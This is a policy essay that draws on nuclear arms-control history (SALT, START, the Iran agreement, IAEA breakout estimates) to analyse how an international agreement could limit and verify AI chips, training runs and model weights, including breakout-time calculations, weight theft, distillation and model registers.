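The 1972 SALT agreement showed what can go wrong when a treaty counts the wrong thing. It limited only launchers, so a country could add warheads by putting new missiles in old silos. Between 1970 and 1975 the United States replaced 550 single-warhead Minuteman missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each. This added 1,100 warheads without any new silos, and the Soviet Union soon did something similar.

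A ceiling on the number of chips would have the same flaw. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100. If a party allowed a million chips replaced its H100s with TPUv7s, the most computation it could use in 90 days of training would rise from 3.1 × 10²⁷ to about 7.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The change can happen quickly. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but their total computing power doubled, so the average chip shipped became about 20% more powerful in three months. Scher and colleagues would slow this by restricting research on better chips.

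Later treaties moved from launchers to warheads. START assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many a particular missile carried. New START counted the actual warheads on each missile, so inspectors had to visit a base, choose a missile and look at its front end with the warheads under covers. It still counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry many more.

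START's simpler rule would suit chips well. A treaty could assign each chip model a number of H100-equivalents and add them up. Chip makers publish their products' speeds because customers want to know them, so this would need much less intrusion than counting warheads did. Inspectors could test samples of any new model, particularly one a government had made for its own use. Under START, the two sides shared most of the data from their missile flight tests for a similar reason.

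The definition of an H100-equivalent would need care. Scher and colleagues base it on 16-bit arithmetic, while Epoch AI uses 8-bit. For a chip with no special 8-bit mode, Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed, so the chip counts for only about half as much as it would in the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues also give a measure that largely avoids this, in which they multiply speed by the number of bits:

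H100 at 16 bits: 989 trillion operations per second × 16 = 15,824 trillion

H100 at 8 bits: 1,979 trillion operations per second × 8 = 15,832 trillion

Even a well-defined limit on computing speed leaves out memory bandwidth, which often determines how quickly a chip can generate text. Nvidia's H20, designed to fit American export controls on China, has only about 15% of an H100's speed but about 20% more memory bandwidth. Under a ceiling on speed, a party could swap each H100 for between six and seven H20s and end up with about eight times the memory bandwidth. That would be valuable for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating text. Epoch AI's figures suggest a wider trend in this direction, with the world's capacity for running AI agents growing 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

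The draft treaty's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes for unregistered groups of chips partly deals with this. Fourteen H20s would exceed it, although together they are only about as fast as two H100s. A national ceiling could also limit total memory, and perhaps memory bandwidth, in addition to total speed.

The choice of unit would also affect who gains from a ceiling. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data, reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% by computing power. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. If both countries could hold the same number of chips, the United States would keep an advantage. Equal limits on computing power would require it to give up most of what it has, since about 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone there.

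SALT dealt with such a mismatch by allowing unequal numbers. The Soviet Union could keep about 2,350 missile launchers and the United States about 1,700, partly because the Americans were ahead in warheads and bombers. Congress objected and asked that future treaties set equal limits. A chip ceiling that froze current holdings would leave the United States with about seven times as much computing power as China, which would probably object at least as strongly as Congress did.

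## Calculating breakout time for an inference fleet

An owner who stays within a limit on chips may still have enough of them to carry out a prohibited training run. Anyone drafting limits on both chips and training runs therefore needs to know how long an owner who decided to break the agreement would take to finish such a run. Nuclear analysts call this breakout time, and they have estimated it for years because uranium enrichment equipment can also do both permitted and prohibited work.

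About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 separates out. A plant that makes reactor fuel can make bomb material by feeding its product through the centrifuges again.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares AI training to enrichment and chips to uranium, as the scarce input that governments might regulate. Centrifuges are a closer match to chips for calculating breakout time, because both can be reused, whereas enrichment uses up uranium.

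### How the IAEA decides how often to inspect

The IAEA begins with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country might be able to make one bomb. It then estimates how long the country would need to turn that material into finished metal bomb components. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA said that the time to detect a diversion should roughly match this conversion time, and set detection goals for three classes of material.

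| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium at 20% or above, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times assume that the country has already built its secret workshops, practised with dummy materials, and made the other parts of the bomb. Under those assumptions, converting metal takes less than the one month set as the goal. A government that diverted metal the day after an inspection could have its components ready before the next one.

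### How the 2015 agreement lengthened Iran's breakout time

Analysts usually defined breakout for Iran as the time needed to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. JINSA (2022), an American think tank critical of the 2015 agreement, lists four factors that determine this time: the size of the stockpile, how enriched it is, and the number and efficiency of the centrifuges.

Enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to make bomb material, as the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) explains. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove about 800 of the other atoms to reach 3.5% uranium-235 and about 965 in total to reach 20%, but only about 27 more to reach 90%.

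Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran had about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20% and was running more than 10,000 first-generation (IR-1) centrifuges. Estimates put its breakout time at two to three months. The 2015 agreement allowed only 5,060 IR-1s to enrich uranium, capped enrichment at 3.67%, and limited the stockpile to 300 kg. The Obama administration said this extended breakout time to about a year.

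A rough calculation gives the same answer. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and an IR-1 does about 0.9 of them a year. Making one bomb's worth from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units, of which the permitted stockpile represented about 900:

time = work still needed ÷ (centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year)

(5,400 − 900) ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1 year

Negotiators could allow Iran more centrifuges for the same breakout time if it held less enriched uranium. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that a four-week breakout would take about 30,000 IR-1 centrifuges with 1,800 kg of uranium enriched to 3.5%, but 65,000 with only 300 kg.

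The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) expected the one-year breakout time to fall to four months by the agreement's thirteenth year, even if Iran complied, because the agreement would let Iran install better centrifuges. It fell sooner, after the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. By December 2020 breakout time was down to three or four months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021). By November 2024 it was a week or less, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

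After a week-long breakout, Iran would still have had to turn the gas into metal, build the weapon and fit it to a missile before it had a usable bomb. Former American officials thought this might take about a year, while the estimate in a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 was about two. Breakout time also measures capacity, not intent. It fell sharply in 2019 and 2020 while Iran announced each breach to inspectors in advance, apparently to put pressure on the other parties.

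### Warheads in storage

Breakout was also possible under arsenal treaties such as New START, which limited deployed warheads but not those in storage. The United States kept roughly 1,900 warheads in reserve and had reduced each of its 400 Minuteman III missiles to a single warhead, although many could carry three. Crews could have loaded stored weapons onto bombers within days. Missiles would have taken much longer, because submarines would have had to return to port and technicians would have had to work through the silos one at a time.

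The 1991 START treaty dealt with part of this problem. It let a side reduce the number of warheads counted for a type of missile. But if the side removed more than two from each missile, it also had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a smaller one. Reloading the missiles would then have required new hardware as well as stored warheads.

An inference fleet resembles a missile carrying fewer warheads than it can hold, because both are legal but could be put to a prohibited use. The two nuclear rivals could tolerate each other's stored warheads partly because each already had more than enough weapons to destroy the other, so a few hundred more would have changed little. A prohibited AI model, however, might give its owner a capability the other side lacked entirely.

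### The same calculation for chips

For an inference fleet, breakout time has two parts:

breakout time = conversion time + run time

Conversion time is how long the owner needs to move chips from serving customers to training. Run time is the required FLOP divided by the speed the chips achieve together.

At 40% utilisation, a million H100-equivalents perform 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ a day. They would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 3 days and 10²⁷ in about 29. The last column of the table gives the largest fleet that would still need two months for the run. JINSA argued that a breakout time under two months could leave the United States and its partners too little time to detect and respond to an Iranian rush to build a bomb.

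| Prohibited run | Run time with 100,000 H100s | Run time with 1 million H100s | Largest fleet that still needs two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 480 H100s |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours | 4,800 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 48,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 480,000 |

A million H100-equivalents is no longer an unusually large fleet. Chinese owners together held slightly more than that at the end of 2025. If China now has about a tenth of the world's 50 to 60 million, the formula implies that it could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in five or six days.

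National totals are the right starting point for a treaty, because a government could requisition chips from companies that do no frontier research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Most of the rest belongs to other businesses, but it could still be used for a prohibited training run.

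It is harder to establish how many of a company's chips serve customers. Dean and Larsen describe an illustrative company that uses 19% of its compute solely to serve customers and leaves 7% idle. If a company with a million H100s split them this way, its customer-serving chips alone would need about five months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The idle 7% could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks without any customer noticing, although some idle chips are spares or under repair.

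If the company slowed down as Dean and Larsen propose, 51% of its compute would be used only to serve customers. If switched to training, those chips could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight weeks. The company would be no closer to breakout overall, because it would still have the same million chips. Moving research chips to serving customers probably lengthens breakout a little, since they already have the software and networks for training. But the company would keep its capacity to break out, and an auditor who saw capabilities research fall to 20% of compute might easily think it had lost it.

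### What the formula leaves out

A real run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take far longer than three days. The formula assumes that a developer can divide a run among any number of chips without losing efficiency, and the training of Llama 3.1 405B shows why this is not possible. Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 H100s, in groups of 128 that each held a full copy. In each step, the groups split a batch of about 2,000 passages of text and then combined their results. A million H100s would form about 7,800 such groups, so most of them would have no text to process.

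A developer can use more chips by training on larger batches, but beyond some size each extra passage improves the model less. It can also spread each copy of the model over more chips, but the chips then spend more of their time exchanging data. Training is also sequential, since each step starts from the weights that the last one produced. Llama 3.1 405B took roughly a million steps. If every step took at least a second, a run of that length would last at least about 12 days, however many chips it used. The one-second minimum is an assumption, but some minimum exists, and it matters most when a very large fleet attempts a fairly small run.

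Utilisation is better documented, at least for runs of this size. Meta measured 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384, so the usual assumption of 40% is reasonable at that scale. It is not a safe assumption for a million chips bought for inference. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation as an open research problem.

Meta also counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. More than 90% of the training time was still productive. At the same fault rate per chip, a run on a million chips would be interrupted about every three minutes, so it would need software that could carry on without the faulty chips instead of restarting each time.

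The network could be the largest obstacle. A group of chips that runs a large model already has fast links inside it, but a fleet built only for inference may have slow links between groups, and companies may spread it over many cities. Scher and Thiergart warn that newer training methods could still let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips share one large run. New network equipment might take weeks to install if it is already in a warehouse, or many months if the owner has to order it.

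Data, code and staff add little to breakout time if the owner prepares in advance. The training text for a large run fits on a few hard drives, and a small team could test the software on permitted runs. The IAEA assumes such preparation when it estimates conversion times for uranium. It would be sensible to do the same for AI, because a government that planned to cheat would write its code beforehand.

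| Correction | Probable effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 41% on 16,384 chips, lower on much larger fleets | Measured up to that size |
| Hardware faults | Less than 10% of time lost | Measured up to that size |
| Splitting the run | A minimum of perhaps 12 days | Number of steps known for one model, shortest step assumed |
| Network | Weeks to many months | Guess |
| Data, code and staff | Little if prepared | Data size is known, preparation is a guess |
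| Failed attempts | Anything from a few days to a whole extra run | Guess |
| Lost customer service | Political and financial cost more than delay | Guess |

Suppose that only half of a fleet of a million H100s is suitable for training, that utilisation falls to 30%, that faults waste 10% of the time, and that conversion takes two weeks. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP then takes about 86 days, so breakout takes about 100 days instead of 29. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 9 days, or 12 if the limit on steps applies, and conversion takes up more than half of the breakout time. For smaller runs, breakout time is almost entirely conversion time, so it depends mainly on the guesses in the table and very little on the number of chips.

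A breakout estimate also has to account for the loss of customer service. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, and if it took its whole fleet away from them, everyone would know within minutes. An owner who wanted to stay hidden would use a small part of the fleet and accept a longer run. With 10% of a million H100s, 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29 days. Inspectors should calculate breakout time both for the whole fleet and for a small part used in secret.

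### A stored model as a head start

A country with uranium enriched to 20% has already done most of the work of reaching weapons grade, and a developer with a strong pretrained model has similarly little left to do. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model and about 147,000 more to turn it into R1, which is much better at reasoning. Training V3 therefore took about 95% of the total chip-hours, a larger share than the enrichment work already done at 20%.

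If the same proportions held for a model that took 10²⁶ total FLOP, an owner who already had the pretrained version would need only another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the formula, 100,000 H100s could do this in about a day and a half instead of 29 days. The real time would be longer, since reinforcement learning also proceeds in steps, and each step has to wait while the model writes long attempts at its tasks.

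The share of training compute used for pre-training varies a great deal. xAI indicated that it used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, so the pretrained model would have accounted for only about half the total. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning, starting from an old pretrained model saves a smaller share of the compute.

A thousand H100s would take about three days to pass the 10²³ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues set for post-training older models. An inference fleet would need almost no conversion to do this, because much of reinforcement learning is inference.

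The comparison with uranium does not hold for reducing the stock. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015, and inspectors could weigh what was left. Inspectors cannot be sure that a developer has given up a model, because copies may remain. Enrichment also uses up the stockpile, whereas one stored model can be the starting point for any number of prohibited runs.

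An AI agreement could still borrow the IAEA's practice of checking the most dangerous stocks most often. A party that had only chips might need less frequent checks than one that also had a pretrained model just short of the prohibited capability. Inspectors would have to assume that a party held every model it had trained, and probably every published model.

Breakout time also shrinks as algorithms improve and fleets grow. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold in a year, a million H100s could produce in 5 days what used to take 29. If the fleet also grew 2.6-fold, as the world's stock of chips recently has, the same work would take less than 2 days. Iran's breakout time was due to fall from a year to four months over thirteen years for much the same reason.

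### Ways to lengthen breakout

Run time lengthens in direct proportion as the number of chips falls, but a treaty would need much deeper cuts than the Iran agreement, which reduced working centrifuges by about half. To make a 10²⁷ FLOP run take a year, it would have to limit a party to about 79,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of what Chinese owners held at the end of 2025. For 10²⁴ FLOP the limit would be 79. No government that wanted its citizens to keep using AI would accept such a ceiling, so a treaty with the low caps that some safety researchers favour cannot rely on chip limits for a long breakout time.

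Breaking the fleet into smaller sites lengthens breakout time only if the sites cannot work together. A site with 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months to complete 10²⁶ FLOP alone, but 20 such sites with good links could do it in a month. Slow links between groups of chips, of the kind Scher and Thiergart propose, would therefore help more than distance, because the owner would first have to replace the network equipment, and breakout time would depend on how long that took. The parties could also borrow from START's rule about warhead platforms by removing and destroying the fast switches and cables, so that an owner would have to buy new ones. Inspectors could then watch for unusual orders at the few companies that make such equipment.

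This would also restrict research the agreement allowed and require companies to give up very expensive equipment. Like any restriction on links, it would do little against a run small enough to fit inside one group of chips.

Switching off spare chips also lengthens breakout time, though by less than disabling centrifuges did. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed before the agreement and could keep 6,104. Most of the others went into storage under IAEA monitoring. To bring them back, Iran would have had to reinstall fragile machines and connect them with pipes, and some would probably have broken. A data centre that has only been switched off could be running again within hours or days. To make a restart take weeks, an agreement would have to require storing the chips elsewhere or removing their power and cooling equipment.

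Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if working chips are gathered in one facility, the power to all of them can be cut from a single point. An agreement could require this as soon as a monitoring system raised an alarm. But the switch would be on the suspected party's territory, and that party's soldiers could send the inspectors home and turn the power back on. The other side would at least know immediately that something was wrong, and breakout time would then be the time it had to act.

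### Time to detect, decide and respond

An agreement provides useful warning only if:

detection time + decision time + response time < breakout time

Detection could be quick inside a monitored data centre. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues' power meter usually caught large disguised runs within a day. The declarations that Scher and colleagues would require every 90 days would be too infrequent, because a million H100s could, in theory, complete 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days. If an agreement followed the IAEA's rule of matching detection time to conversion time, it would need checks at least every few weeks for a fleet that size, and continuous monitoring for lower caps.

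Governments usually take longer to respond to a violation than instruments take to detect it. In October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba eight days after an American aircraft photographed the Soviet missiles there. That response was exceptionally fast, and the photographs were clear. The dispute over Russia's banned missile lasted five years. An eight-day response would be fast enough for the 100-day breakout in the corrected example, but it would use up a third of the breakout time for 10²⁶ FLOP.

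Responding also takes time, and how much depends on what the other side wants to achieve. If it only wants to avoid falling behind, it can start its own prohibited run. With an equal fleet and equal preparation, it would finish later than the cheater by the time it took to detect the violation and decide to respond. A two-week delay might be tolerable unless the first model could do something decisive in that time. But this response leaves both sides with the model the agreement was meant to prevent. If the other side wants to stop the run, its response has to take effect before the cheater has useful weights, which may be well before the run ends.

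*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time a government would have if two rivals paused AI development and one secretly resumed. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because most of its progress comes from the leader's discoveries and it learns less from them as the gap closes. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. After a year of compliance the follower would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. A monitoring system that took ten months to raise the alarm would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later, even though the visible gap between the two countries had not changed.

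The figures come from assumptions Gan chose for illustration, including compute that doubles every six months. They are much longer than the run times above because Gan's follower has to do the research that leads to a better model, while the chip formula assumes the owner already knows what to train. The longer times are more realistic for a country that is really behind, and the shorter ones apply to a developer that has spent the pause collecting better methods without using them.

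The model also supports combining a pause with a chip ceiling. Growth in compute shortens the follower's catch-up time, so a ceiling that froze the stock of chips would stop the decline, unless better algorithms continued it. Equal rivals would still have less time to react, because a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start.

Some responses to a breakout can make the next one harder to detect. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors into those sites since. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA has been unable to verify a stock of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which it should normally check every month. Iran told the agency in November that talks on inspections could not go ahead while the United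 States threatened further attacks. The bombing wrecked much of the equipment that determined how fast Iran could enrich uranium, but analysts can no longer calculate Iran's breakout time with any confidence because they don't know how much uranium is left or where it is.

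## Dealing with the weights a run leaves behind

A training run leaves a working model that its owner can start using the same day, whereas a nuclear test uses up the device. The test's measurements and the people who have learned from them can stay valuable for decades, but a state that wants another explosion has to build another bomb.

The product is also very easy to move. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. A 10-gigabit link carries 10¹⁰ bits a second, so sending the model across it takes:

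8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

Copying a model's weights produces an exact duplicate and leaves the original in place. If inspectors discover a prohibited run after it has finished, the weights may already be stored in several locations.

### Bomb-making skill can be lost

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh challenged the belief that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which can be written down, from tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice or from someone who already has it. Riding a bicycle takes tacit knowledge, and most people who can do it could not explain how. If bomb-making also depends on tacit knowledge, the ability to do it could disappear once the last experienced designers died without training successors.

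Their best evidence is how much trouble countries had copying a bomb that already existed. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* gives the details in a chapter written with Spinardi. Soviet designers had a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to build theirs, slightly longer than the original had taken. The British team took five years, even though it included scientists who had worked on the American bomb and wrote a manual from memory. Its explosive castings kept shrinking unevenly, so the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. American officials said that Pakistan received a proven Chinese design and then needed several years to master it.

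MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. By their accounts, a new designer took about five years to become useful, and the country had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One designer had tried and failed to put everything into a classified textbook.

This evidence has some weaknesses, most of which MacKenzie acknowledges. The countries that copied the bomb also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, so not all of their delays came from a lack of design skill. Some designers wanted to prevent a complete test ban, which gave them a reason to stress how much they learned from testing. A crude bomb probably takes less skill than the compact weapons they worked on. The history is fairly convincing evidence that bombs are hard to copy, but weaker evidence that people could forget how to make them.

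Running a finished AI model takes much less skill. The American research organisation RAND concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that someone who stole a model's weights would need only its architecture, meaning the structure the weights fit into, and enough chips to run it. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. About a week after the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, a programmer published free software that ran the smallest version on a laptop.

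In a sense, weights are tacit knowledge that can be copied. Nobody can write down the rules a large model follows when it fixes a program or translates a poem, but anyone who has the file can duplicate it. Weights also don't deteriorate. Bombs corrode and their radioactive materials decay, and MacKenzie describes how replacement parts never quite match the originals. The drive that stores a model's weights will eventually fail, but a copy made before then is identical to the original.

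The argument about tacit knowledge applies better to training models than to running them. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), the know-how behind better AI systems is spread across code, documents, experiments and people, and cannot be isolated in a single file as weights can. A long halt to large training runs might therefore erode some of the skill needed for them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that make nuclear disarmament harder to reverse. A drafter could hope for a similar effect in AI, though stored models that can write training code would preserve part of the skill.

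### Leaks, open releases and imitation

Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone posted a download link on a public forum. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer had leaked an older model. Neither leak required a sophisticated attack. RAND counted them as one, or arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model among the most capable of its time.

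Companies also release weights deliberately. Klyman and Piliero noted in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that many models just one generation behind the best were free to download, and that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further. China has since embraced open release, which researchers told CBS News is narrowing the gap with the United States (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, 2026). An agreement could forbid future releases, but it couldn't recall models that people have already downloaded.

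A rival can also imitate a model without having its weights, through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies, including those three, in a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies said distillation was the core of all six companies' development strategy and had made their work much faster and cheaper.

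The accusations come from a competitor and a rival government. As EconoTimes noted in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), the published figures do not show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. But a rough calculation suggests that a cap on training runs would not prevent it. Suppose each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, for a total of 1.6 × 10¹⁰, and the imitator's model used 10¹¹ weights to process each token. Training takes about six operations per weight per token:

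6 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 10²² FLOP

That is a tenth of the 10²³ FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow for post-training, which is the lowest limit in any of the proposals. To prevent imitation, an agreement would have to control who can use the strongest models and how much they can use them.

Theft by states is harder to document. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the few known leaks are a poor guide to what intelligence services may already have.

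A state that steals a model gets its capabilities without a training run, so even perfect monitoring of training would not detect a violation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty closed a similar gap by forbidding countries without nuclear weapons to manufacture "or otherwise acquire" them. An AI agreement should likewise prohibit parties from acquiring models they would not be allowed to train.

### What it would take to stop a state from stealing weights

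RAND interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, never on staff computers |
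| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving users; eight independent layers |

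According to the report, SL5 was "currently not possible" and reaching it would probably require government help. The experts disagreed most about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Companies have aimed lower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy that required protection against criminals, insiders and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, but not against states that develop new attacks for a particular target. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said laboratories sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which would not meet even SL2.

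A task force that includes security staff from the leading laboratories wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft would keep the most sensitive weights in enclaves with no outside connection, each within a single building. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop anyone from sending the weights out over the network even if every other defence failed. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. Until those exist, a drafter should probably assume that a rival state could steal any model it wanted badly enough.

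Better security would slow the spread of models between countries, but it would do little to show that a country was complying with an agreement. The security levels protect a company from outsiders, and a government that wants weights from a company on its own territory can demand them. RAND acknowledges that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home.

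### Registering existing models

Most proposals let people keep using models from before the agreement, so a party caught with a dangerous model could say it predated the agreement, much as the Soviet Union explained away its unlisted SS-23 missiles. A register of existing models could prevent this excuse.

Parties could set up such a register without showing each other any weights if each submitted a cryptographic hash of every model it held on the day the agreement began. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the contents. If an inspector later questioned a model, its owner could compute the hash again and show that the file was on the list. A party could not register a model it had yet to train, because it would not know the hash.

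The register would not show whether a party had listed everything, but a party that left a model off could never use it openly without appearing to have broken the agreement. This makes the register one of the least burdensome useful provisions an agreement could include. Its main practical drawback is that any permitted change to a model means its hash no longer matches the register. The leaked Mistral model, for example, was a compressed version, so almost every number in it differed from the original.

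Inspectors would therefore also need a looser fingerprint that can match a model to modified versions of it. They could compare two sets of weights directly, since a model's weights usually stay close to those of the model it came from after some further training. They could also ask both models the same unusual questions and compare the answers. A determined owner could defeat the direct comparison by reordering the model's internal units, which changes the file but not the model's behaviour. It would be simpler to require owners to register each new version along with a record of how they made it.

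### Why nobody can prove a deletion

A country that cuts up a missile in front of inspectors needs a factory and months of work to replace it. Copying a terabyte of weights takes 13 minutes, so another copy may already exist when inspectors watch someone delete them.

An inspector can prove that a particular drive no longer holds a file by sending it as much random data as it can store, then asking for all of it back. The drive can return the data only if it has overwritten everything else. This test covers only that drive, so to rule out copies elsewhere, the inspector would have to repeat it on every drive in the country.

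South Africa, the only country to build nuclear weapons and then give them all up, shows why nuclear disarmament is easier to check than the deletion of weights. It dismantled its six bombs before announcing in 1993 that they had existed. IAEA inspectors could still check its account, largely by comparing the remaining enriched uranium with the records of the plant that had produced it. Any missing uranium would have shown up as a shortfall, but copying weights uses up nothing that an inspector could measure.

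Deletion is more believable if inspectors have controlled the weights since training began. Suppose two governments allow one joint run above the cap, for safety research, in a building that can send out a total of one megabit per second. Sending out a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days. If inspectors destroyed every drive in the building within a day of the last training step, at most 11 gigabytes of the final weights, about 1% of the file, could have gone out over the network. Someone could still have sent out an earlier version during a long run, or carried out a drive, so the building would also need guards and searches.

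Models that already exist can't be controlled this way. An agreement could still require parties to delete them or lock them away under joint seal, but compliance would rest mostly on trust. The requirement might have some effect, because a company could not sell access to a model it claimed to have deleted, and employees who knew about a hidden copy could report it. But neither the lost sales nor the risk of a report would stop a small government team from keeping a copy.

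### Locking weights to approved hardware

An agreement could limit the hardware that can run weights instead of trying to remove the weights themselves. A partial precedent is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union. They quote a former American official, Jason Matheny, who wants an equivalent for AI that each side would be glad for the other to have.

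Sharing locks for AI chips may be harder, because such locks would certainly be complex. A study by Ding, which Hatz reviews, found that sharing the more complex nuclear safety and security technologies requires close technical cooperation and considerable trust, because each side risks revealing secrets.

The lock could go on the weights or on the chips. To lock the weights, the owner encrypts them so that only certain chips can decrypt them, which makes a stolen file useless elsewhere. The lock fails if anyone has kept an unencrypted copy. Bombs do not have this problem, because nobody can duplicate a bomb without its lock. The lock on the weights also has to withstand attacks on the hardware. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), even the most advanced such systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. Thiergart and colleagues add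 that commercial chip makers do not try to defend against physical attacks. A government that owns the building could take its time trying such attacks.

In the second case, the chip runs only models with an approved signature. This would work against old, leaked and stolen weights, but only on chips with the lock, and the millions of chips already in use don't have one. The parties would have to destroy those chips or wait for them to wear out. Whoever decided which models to approve would also have great power over ordinary uses of AI.

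### The deadline for stopping a prohibited run

Since inspectors cannot reliably remove weights after a run, they have to stop it in time. They have even less time than the length of the run suggests, because training produces a usable model well before the last step. The real deadline is when the total computation reaches the cap:

deadline = cap ÷ computing speed of the hidden chips

With 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 290 days, but it passes a cap of 10²⁶ after only 29. If the other side detected the run on day 60 and stopped it on day 90, the cheater would keep a model trained with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the cap. Stopping the run at that point is much better than letting it finish, but it does not prevent a violation.

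A model from an interrupted run is usually somewhat worse than one whose developer planned to stop at that point, because developers adjust the training settings near the end to get the best result. The cheater could probably recover most of the difference with a little more training, so inspectors should not assume an unfinished model is harmless.

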